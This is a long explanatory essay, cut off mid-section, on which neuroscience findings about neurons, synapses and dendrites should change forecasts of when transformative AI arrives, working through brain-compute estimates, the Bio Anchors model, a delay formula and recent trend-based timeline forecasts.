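# Which neuroscience findings about biological computation should move forecasts of machine capability

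## What brains and artificial networks compute with, and what makes a finding relevant to forecasts

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Forecasters have long used the human brain as a reference point because it is a physical system that already does much of the work such AI would do. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) traces this practice to Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who projected when computer hardware would match the brain.

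The brain is much more complicated than the model neurons used in artificial networks. The branches of a single neuron process signals, chemicals such as dopamine alter whole circuits, and some synapses change after a single experience. Such findings could mean that AI is further off than it looks, or they could suggest ways to build it sooner. The right interpretation depends on the mechanism and on how the forecast used the brain.

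### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Its dendrites branch off from the cell body and collect input from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries its output away. A synapse is a junction where a thin gap separates the end of an axon from another neuron, usually at a dendrite.

Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep different concentrations of ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If input pushes the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap to the next neuron, bind to its receptors and raise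 or lower its voltage. Modellers usually summarise the expected size of this change as one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one form of plasticity, the lasting change in the connections or properties of neurons.

Carlsmith lists many things this textbook account leaves out, including direct electrical contacts between neurons, peptides that diffuse through the tissue, and non-neuronal cells called glia. Besides collecting input, dendrites can also process it nonlinearly, sometimes with spikes of their own, before any signal reaches the cell body.

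The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, place about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to the brains of four men and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he could find, of five elderly women, found an average of 67 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting, since the error is less than a factor of two and the other counts have larger errors.

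Carlsmith puts the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Firing rates are about as uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in patients, frequently average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline. Carlsmith prefers 0.1 to 1, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and partly because spikes use energy. He relies on Lennie's 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying Carlsmith's synapse count by his firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. If the true rate is closer to 10 spikes per second, the top of that range rises tenfold.

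### Units, weights and the transformer

Artificial neural networks borrow the outline of all this. In its background paper to the physics Nobel Prize for John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes them as large collections of nodes joined by weighted couplings, with neurons and synapses as the inspiration. Each unit does very little:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

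A unit in an artificial network multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and applies one fixed nonlinear function f to the total. A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero. Neuroscientists use a similar simplified model, the point neuron, which sums its inputs, applies one nonlinear function and has no spatial structure. The unit's output y is a single number with no timing information, so it is usually compared to a neuron's firing rate over some interval rather than to a single spike.

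Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, and a loss function scores how wrong it was. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new data. In artificial networks, this procedure solves the credit assignment problem of working out which connections to change, and how, to improve an outcome.

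Most leading language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits its input into a sequence of items (for text, words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. In a self-attention layer, every item produces a query, a key and a value, each also a list of numbers. For each item, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the items, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Information can therefore pass between any two items in a single step. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that older recurrent designs might need several steps to carry information across the sequence. In models that generate text, a mask hides later positions, so each word depends only on what came before it.

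Biological plausibility had little to do with the transformer's success. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) attributes its dominance to how well it scales on existing hardware. The transformer differs considerably from the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of the brain's neurons spike at any moment, that the timing of a spike carries information down to the millisecond, and that the cortex has at least as many feedback connections as forward ones. The genome also specifies an architecture before learning starts, and the whole brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The difference in feedback is smaller than it sounds for a language model, which takes its own output as input while generating text.

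### Three routes from a finding to a date

A brain finding can raise the amount of computation that a forecaster thinks human-level performance needs. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for hardware that could run far larger networks, argues that 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights) may be too few for human-level intelligence, because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. The number needed might be 10¹⁵, or even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. The paper offers this as a reasonable hypothesis and leaves open whether future AI will need such models. A forecaster who accepted it would not expect human-level intelligence until models were a thousand to a billion times larger than 10¹² parameters.

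A neuroscience finding can reveal an algorithm that machines lack, such as a way to learn a new skill from a few attempts, or point to a cheaper way of doing the same work. If sparse spiking allowed a chip to run a given network on a hundredth of the power, developers would be able to run more AI sooner on the same budget.

A single finding may push a forecast in both directions. Suppose one neuron turns out to compute as much as a small network. The brain then performs more computation than a count of its synapses implies, which suggests that machines will match it later. But an engineer might copy the neuron's mechanism and get more out of each artificial unit, which suggests an earlier date.

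### What the brain proves, and what it does not

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain the limits of brain-based evidence. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might also do. If it is made of steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, and the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the bridge has no clear answer. The brain is like the steel bridge, and FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) are like the bricks. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. That is an estimate of what would be sufficient, which may be more than the minimum, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still relies on it.

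A discovery that the brain performs more computation than previously estimated raises the amount known to be enough for human abilities, but does not by itself raise the amount needed. Forecasters who used the old estimate as their best guess at the requirement should still raise that guess, though by less than the full difference.

There are reasons to expect the requirement to be lower than the brain's own count. The brain had to fit into a limited volume, run on little energy, grow from a small genome and use slow parts, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), cites these constraints as reasons to think a more efficient design is possible. Some of the brain's intricacy may serve only to meet them and contribute nothing to thinking itself. But Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers,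 expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and take up most of its resources. For those tasks, the requirement would be close to the brain's count. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

Artificial networks can provide evidence that the brain cannot about whether a mechanism is necessary for a task. If a network performs the task without the mechanism, the mechanism is not necessary, however heavily the brain relies on it. One of Carlsmith's 2020 examples of a human task was reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. By late 2026, models, which have no spikes or dopamine, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

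Brain emulation sets a stricter standard than transformative AI has to meet, and it is easy to apply it to forecasts by mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics as well as its outputs, and they consider it unresolved which biological details this takes. Transformative AI needs only the outputs. Some evidence suggests that many details are dispensable even for explaining the brain. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that the brain's learned algorithms depend a lot on its being a brain, but that "surprisingly few details matter". They add simple constraints to ordinary network models, such as non-negative firing and limited energy, and the models then predict the responses of single neurons. This is only indirect evidence for a forecaster, because it concerns which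 algorithm a brain settles on rather than how well that algorithm performs.

### How a missing ingredient can shorten a timeline

Evidence that machines lack some algorithm should make a forecast later than one that assumes present methods suffice, because somebody first has to discover the algorithm. The forecast also depends on what happens after the discovery. Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, takes an extreme position on this in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that large language models will never scale to superintelligence and that a different, brain-like kind of AI will. His existence proof is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and he thinks nobody knows how it works.

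Once somebody makes the discovery, he guesses, training a human-level system from scratch will take about one consumer gaming GPU. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. His timeline is still "probably 5–25 years", and he expects the wait for the discovery to take up nearly all of it.

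The hardware figure rests largely on Byrnes's opinions about what the cortex computes, and *Foom & Doom 1* does not defend it. The structure of the argument does not depend on the figure. The time to transformative AI is the time to find the missing piece plus the time to build and scale a system that has it. If the piece is hard to find but takes little compute to run, the first part is longer and the second shorter. Byrnes used the same distinction in an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, to argue that a given amount of compute may have been ample for human-level AI even if nobody has built it with that amount, because people may not have found the algorithm yet.

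Two papers on the same mechanism can justify moving a forecast in opposite directions. A paper showing that the brain depends on a learning rule that networks lack, without identifying the rule, is a mild reason to expect machines to reach a capability later, while a paper that describes the rule precisely enough for an engineer to program it is a reason to expect the capability sooner.

An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He answers that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes come late, and that researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a useful research tool in the search for the new algorithm. If they do more of the searching than that, the algorithm may be found sooner than it would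 be by human researchers alone.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Whether a particular mechanism should move a forecast comes down to four questions.

1. Is the mechanism shown in living tissue? Experimenters often study synapses in a dish, where they can control the input, and the results may not carry over. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the relative timing of spikes on its two sides. Researchers can reliably produce it in a dish, but Carlsmith quotes a reviewer who considers the direct evidence from living brains limited.

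2. Does task performance depend on it? Carlsmith's test is that a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. Correlation with activity is not enough: blood flow correlates with neural activity too. Even full experimental access can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and manipulate everything, and found interesting structure but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

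3. Can a digital network reproduce its function, and at what cost? The release of neurotransmitter is random, with a probability below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. This sounds expensive to model, but the randomness follows a simple distribution, and Christiano thought it cheap to sample from an approximation. The way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time is more contentious. One published estimate budgets 40 FLOP per spike for it, where the simplest model of a synapse uses a single FLOP in all, and two of Carlsmith's experts thought that modellers could summarise the effect easily or leave it out.

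4. Does it support an ability that current systems lack and transformative AI needs? Both halves have to hold. If models already have the ability by some other means, the mechanism gives no reason to wait. The same goes for an ability that AI could do without and still transform the economy. Answers to this question go out of date fastest, since they depend on what the newest models can do.

A mechanism that fails either of the first two questions is of little use to a forecaster. If it passes both, an efficient digital substitute removes most of the reason to forecast a later date, and can justify an earlier one if machines lack the ability in question. A mechanism supports a later date only if the brain really uses it, digital hardware cannot reproduce it efficiently, and machines cannot gain the corresponding ability in any other way.

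## How an estimate of the brain's computation becomes a date

To turn a finding about neurons into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks (a brain-compute estimate), how many FLOP it would take to train a system that large, and how fast developers are approaching that amount of training compute. Neuroscience mainly informs the brain-compute estimate.

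### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith gets his estimate mostly by budgeting for the brain's own mechanisms. He works out which processes affect the signals that cells send each other, then counts the arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce them:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling covers what happens at a synapse when a spike arrives, and whether the receiving neuron then fires. The estimate for synapses multiplies the number of spikes that reach them each second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by the FLOP needed for each spike.

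The low estimate is one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. A spike either arrives or does not, so the computer can add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage without multiplying first, and one addition is one FLOP. The addition can also be less precise than a standard 32-bit FLOP. Most estimates put the precision of synaptic strength at about five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

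The high estimate is 100 FLOP per spike. It covers the 40-FLOP estimate for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect and leaves a margin for whatever the simple model misses. Multiplying the low estimate of FLOP per spike by the low spike count, and the high estimate by the high count, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This estimate counts no computation for a synapse while no spike arrives. Many brain simulations, however, update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. The total computation is that number multiplied by the operations per update. Carlsmith treats the computation wasted on silent synapses as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's tasks require. If he is wrong, the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

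Firing may add significantly to the estimate, even though the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while the spikes that reach synapses are rare. An "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its input until it hits a threshold, takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks separate ion currents with differential equations, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the two models need about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is still inside the range. Models that follow the dendrites in detail can need far more.

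Carlsmith finds it plausible, though not clear, that learning fits into the same range and that other signalling adds little. He also considers estimates based on function instead of mechanism. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10⁹ calculations per second and scaled this to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such figures less weight because the FLOP/s needed to replicate everything the retina does is uncertain, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Newer network models of retinal neurons give higher estimates, but he considers those even weaker evidence. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, a figure in the middle of the mechanistic range. He puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

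Older estimates of the same kind run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them multiply synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that approach. People who simulate biology in detail get much larger numbers. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, attendees leaned towards levels of detail that need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

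Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith talked to started from simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence that more detail matters, while others started from the full biophysical complexity and wanted evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Carlsmith argues that a forecaster has to bet on where the science will end up, which is a different job from deciding how to do the science. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

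### From FLOP/s to a year

Running a trained system takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated training computation from running computation in a 2020 forecast usually called *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra's central scenarios assumed that a transformative model would need about as much computation to run as the brain does. Training it would then cost:

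training compute = FLOP per second of running × seconds per training example × number of examples

The seconds per example depend on how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be weeks or years for planning a long project. Cotra calculated the training computation for several of these horizons. She then took a weighted average of these estimates and other anchors, including the computation of a human lifetime and that of every animal brain in evolutionary history.

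GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra then forecast the supply of compute by projecting how fast spending would rise, computing would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Together these projections give the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In her median case, supply caught up with the requirement in the 2050s.

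In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander went back over the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then the date looked about twenty years too late, although many of the premises had held up: progress really had come from larger training runs, and effective compute had been a workable measure of it. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumed growth rates with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. The measured figure was 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence, since Cotra's figure already includes algorithms.)

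Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, and on a logarithmic scale this accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 matched the score of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet optimise for it directly. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

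Crox reran Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. The median was 2043 with Davidson's inputs and 2030 with Epoch AI's.

The brain-compute estimate affected the date much less than the growth rate did. Alexander estimates that AI had about twelve orders of magnitude to cover from 2020. That takes 11.7 years at a steady 10.7-fold a year and 21.6 years at a steady 3.6-fold, a difference of about ten years. (Cotra's own date is later still, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.) At 3.6-fold growth, the brain-compute estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date by the same ten years. Alexander also reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

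Some critics had noticed the weak point early. In a review, the blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model rested on one or two loosely estimated inputs, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she had used single values for such inputs instead of distributions. Under her model, dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026 had less than a 10% chance.

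### The delay formula

The part of this method that a neuroscience finding needs is short. Suppose effective compute is C today and grows G-fold a year, so that after t years it is C × Gᵗ. If transformative AI requires R, it arrives when C × Gᵗ = R, which gives

t = log(R / C) / log G

Now suppose a finding multiplies the requirement by k. The new arrival time is log(kR / C) / log G. Subtracting the old one leaves

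delay = log k / log G

The delay does not depend on R or C, so two forecasters who disagree about the requirement by a factor of a million should still agree about the delay if they agree on k and G.

| Requirement rises by a factor of | Delay at G = 3.6 | Delay at G = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |
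| 1,000,000,000 | 16.2 years | 8.7 years |

Because growth is exponential, even a large difference in the estimate changes the date relatively little. At the faster rate, moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range (10¹³ FLOP/s) to the top (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) delays the date by 3.9 years.

The k in the formula is a multiplier on the compute needed to train a brain-like system. It is easy to confuse with the multipliers neuroscience mostly produces, which are on the FLOP/s needed to run one. The two are equal for the lifetime anchor but may differ for a language model, because a larger model usually also needs more data. If the data grow in proportion to the size of the model, a model a thousand times larger takes a million times as much compute to train, and the delay at the faster rate is 5.8 years instead of 2.9.

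The multiplier k also applies to the forecaster's best guess at how much computation a machine would need, not to how much the brain does. If a paper shows that neurons do a thousand times more computation than expected, but engineers could probably replace most of it with methods that need less computation, k might be 5.

### When growth is not steady

If a forecaster expects transformative AI in 2032 and then learns that it requires a thousand times as much compute as they assumed, the delay depends on how fast effective compute grows from 2032 onwards. Current growth is only a guide to that rate.

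Growth could be slower by then. If developers run short of chips, power or money and physical compute stops growing, algorithms improving 3.0-fold a year would take 6.3 years to make up a factor of 1,000. Even that may be optimistic, since some algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If physical compute stopped growing, nobody would discover the larger gain. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time.

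Growth could also be faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic in 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace and that growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to AI assistance. If progress on such tasks follows the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means squaring G. Growth of 10.7-fold a year then becomes about 114-fold, and the delay for a factor of 1,000 shrinks to a year and a half.

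The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

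There is also a less dramatic explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the same blogger who criticised Cotra's model points out that this was a jump by OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar jump in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. On that view, G is higher than it was in 2023 but need not keep climbing.

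The choice of measure adds more uncertainty. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trends to OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting unseen text from the company's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. General measures of capability did not show a matching acceleration. A forecaster who wants one value of G for late 2026 has to decide which of these trends represents progress towards transformative AI, and no measurement settles that.

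### When compute is not the constraint

The formula assumes that a lack of compute is what limits AI. If developers already have more compute than an ability requires, a finding that raises the requirement may not delay the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thought that some ability needed 10²⁴ FLOP, developers train with 10²⁶, and a discovery about neurons raises the requirement tenfold. The new requirement is 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers passed some time ago. If AI still lacks the ability, something other than compute is the limit.

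The missing piece may be an algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised *Biological Anchors* partly on this ground. He expected a change of method that no steady rate of algorithmic progress would capture, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but engineers could in 1920. If the missing algorithm only saves compute, the formula still works, because lacking the algorithm raises the compute requirement. If no affordable amount of compute can substitute for it, k is effectively infinite and the formula gives no useful answer. The delay is then the time people or AI systems take to find the algorithm.

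Alexander wrote in early 2026 that Yudkowsky's new paradigm had not yet appeared, but he credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for earlier dates. If existing methods were going to succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find better ones.

### A human lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor is the simplest way to compare a brain with a training run. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is

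10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-3 used about a tenth of that, at 10²³ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A post about the announcement in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to most of the models.

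So training a leading model may take up to a hundred times the computation of a human lifetime. With Carlsmith's full range for the brain, a lifetime is between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and at the top of that range most of these models trained on less than one lifetime's worth. Even a large increase in the brain estimate would not move the forecast date much. If dendrites raised the estimate a thousandfold from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a lifetime would be 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times Kaplan's ceiling. At 10.7-fold annual growth, developers gain a factor of ten in effective compute in about a year.

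Models with this much training still lack some things that people can do, so the amount of computation cannot fully explain what a system can do. One possible reason is Steven Byrnes's missing algorithm. Another is that the lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which gave the infant brain its starting structure. The comparison is also uneven because a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, while much of a brain's effort goes to seeing and moving.

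Training compute has become a poor guide to capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three successive models that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster looking only at the first stage would have missed them.

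### What machines do without the brain's special parts

For many abilities, the record of existing AI is now better evidence than any count of synapses. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem asks whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reported that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample and that a formal version of the proof passed computer checkers. Two months earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems. An Anthropic model produced the proof, which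 Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, working with AI agents and backed by a team, led most of the work, according to Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, but an eightfold rise is large enough to be some evidence of higher productivity.

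Companies keep the designs of unreleased models private, so outsiders cannot rule out that some borrow mechanisms from biology. The designs they have published are transformers that learn by backpropagation, and none needs dendrites that compute or a chemical like dopamine. A forecaster can therefore stop adding years for such mechanisms when predicting machines' mathematical ability, even if human mathematicians rely on them.

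The evidence is indirect for abilities that machines do not yet have. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% belief that some neural mechanism is necessary for running a research project over several months. The forecaster thinks that machines without the mechanism had a 50% chance of managing research mathematics if it is necessary for such projects, and an 80% chance if it is not. After seeing these machines succeed at the mathematics, the forecaster should lower the 30% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.56), or about 21%. The inputs are invented, but success at one task is typically modest evidence about a different one, and the less the tasks have in common, the smaller the change should be.

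People keep several advantages that a brain mechanism might explain:

- They learn a new skill or concept from far less data, which researchers call better sample efficiency.
- They go on learning for decades without losing most of what they knew. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, and picks up new things mainly from the examples and notes in its input (in-context learning).
- They are still needed for judgement in long projects where nobody can quickly check the answer. METR's evidence of faster progress comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts how far it carries over to messier work.
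- They handle unfamiliar objects and places more reliably than robots do.
- Their brains use far less power.

These do not all matter equally for a forecast. An AI that used far more than the brain's 20 watts could still transform the economy if its work was worth more than the electricity it used. An AI that could never learn a job while doing it would find that harder, unless its developers could retrain it cheaply and often.

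### Where a brain finding can still enter a forecast

Recent forecasts mostly don't use estimates of the brain's computation. The AI Futures Model, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, first estimates when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimates the date by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or the revenue of the leading AI company. It then simulates how automated research would accelerate further progress.

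Extrapolating from programmers' speed-up gives a date without using synapse counts or firing rates. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times, guessed that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and set the milestone at 20 times. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Forecasts of this kind change quickly when measurements do. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than he had expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to METR's study of Anthropic. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that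 AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, fitted less than three months earlier, had given under a 4% chance of progress as fast as they inferred from METR's report.

A trend in measured performance already reflects the effects of whatever machines lack. If lacking some neural mechanism slows learning, the trend has risen despite that slowdown, so adding a delay for the mechanism to a forecast based on the trend would count the slowdown twice.

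A finding can still matter if it gives a reason to expect the trend to break. Suppose neuroscientists showed that people manage months-long projects using a kind of learning that models lack, and that longer context windows and more frequent retraining do not replace it. AI could then keep improving at short tasks but stall at long ones. A forecaster using the AI Futures Model would represent this by raising the capability level the milestone requires or by flattening the curve that leads to it.

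If a finding supplies a usable algorithm that cuts training compute by a factor of m, it brings the date forward by log m / log G years, which is about a year for a tenfold saving at 10.7-fold yearly growth. But the 3.0-fold yearly gain from algorithms already consists of discoveries like this, wherever researchers got the idea, so the forecast should move only if the saving is larger than such discoveries usually provide.

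Estimates of the brain's computation still mostly affect the late part of a forecast's probability distribution. Alexander observes that most people who still expect remote dates think the present approach will fail. If it does, measured trends will be a poor guide to the next approach, and forecasters will again need an independent estimate of how much computation intelligence takes. Someone who gives that outcome a 10% chance should respond to a large upward revision of the brain estimate by stretching that tenth of the distribution toward later dates and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

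## How much computation a single neuron performs

The estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain assumes that predicting whether a neuron will fire takes little computation. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much it takes. In 2020 three neuroscientists needed an artificial network of about 10 million parameters to imitate one simulated neuron. If every neuron in the brain required a network that size, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. Another group has since imitated the same neuron with about 8,000 parameters.

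### Spikes inside the dendrites

Most of the evidence concerns pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their excitatory synapses release the neurotransmitter glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but at the neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion plugs their channel and almost no current passes. When neighbouring synapses raise the local voltage, the magnesium leaves, positive ions flow in and the voltage rises further, which unplugs more receptors. If enough synapses are active close together, this feedback escalates into an NMDA spike, a surge of voltage that stays mostly within one stretch of dendrite and lasts for tens of milliseconds.

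A standard formula gives the share of receptors that are unplugged at a voltage of V millivolts:

share = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−γV))

The constant γ sets how steeply the unblocked share of NMDA receptor conductance rises with voltage. Beniaguev, Segev and London set it to 0.08 in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). At that value, the share is 0.6% at −80 millivolts, which is near rest, 13% at −40 and 42% at −20. Active synapses raise the local voltage, so a synapse has a much larger effect when its neighbours are active. A point neuron cannot reproduce this, because it gives each input a fixed weight.

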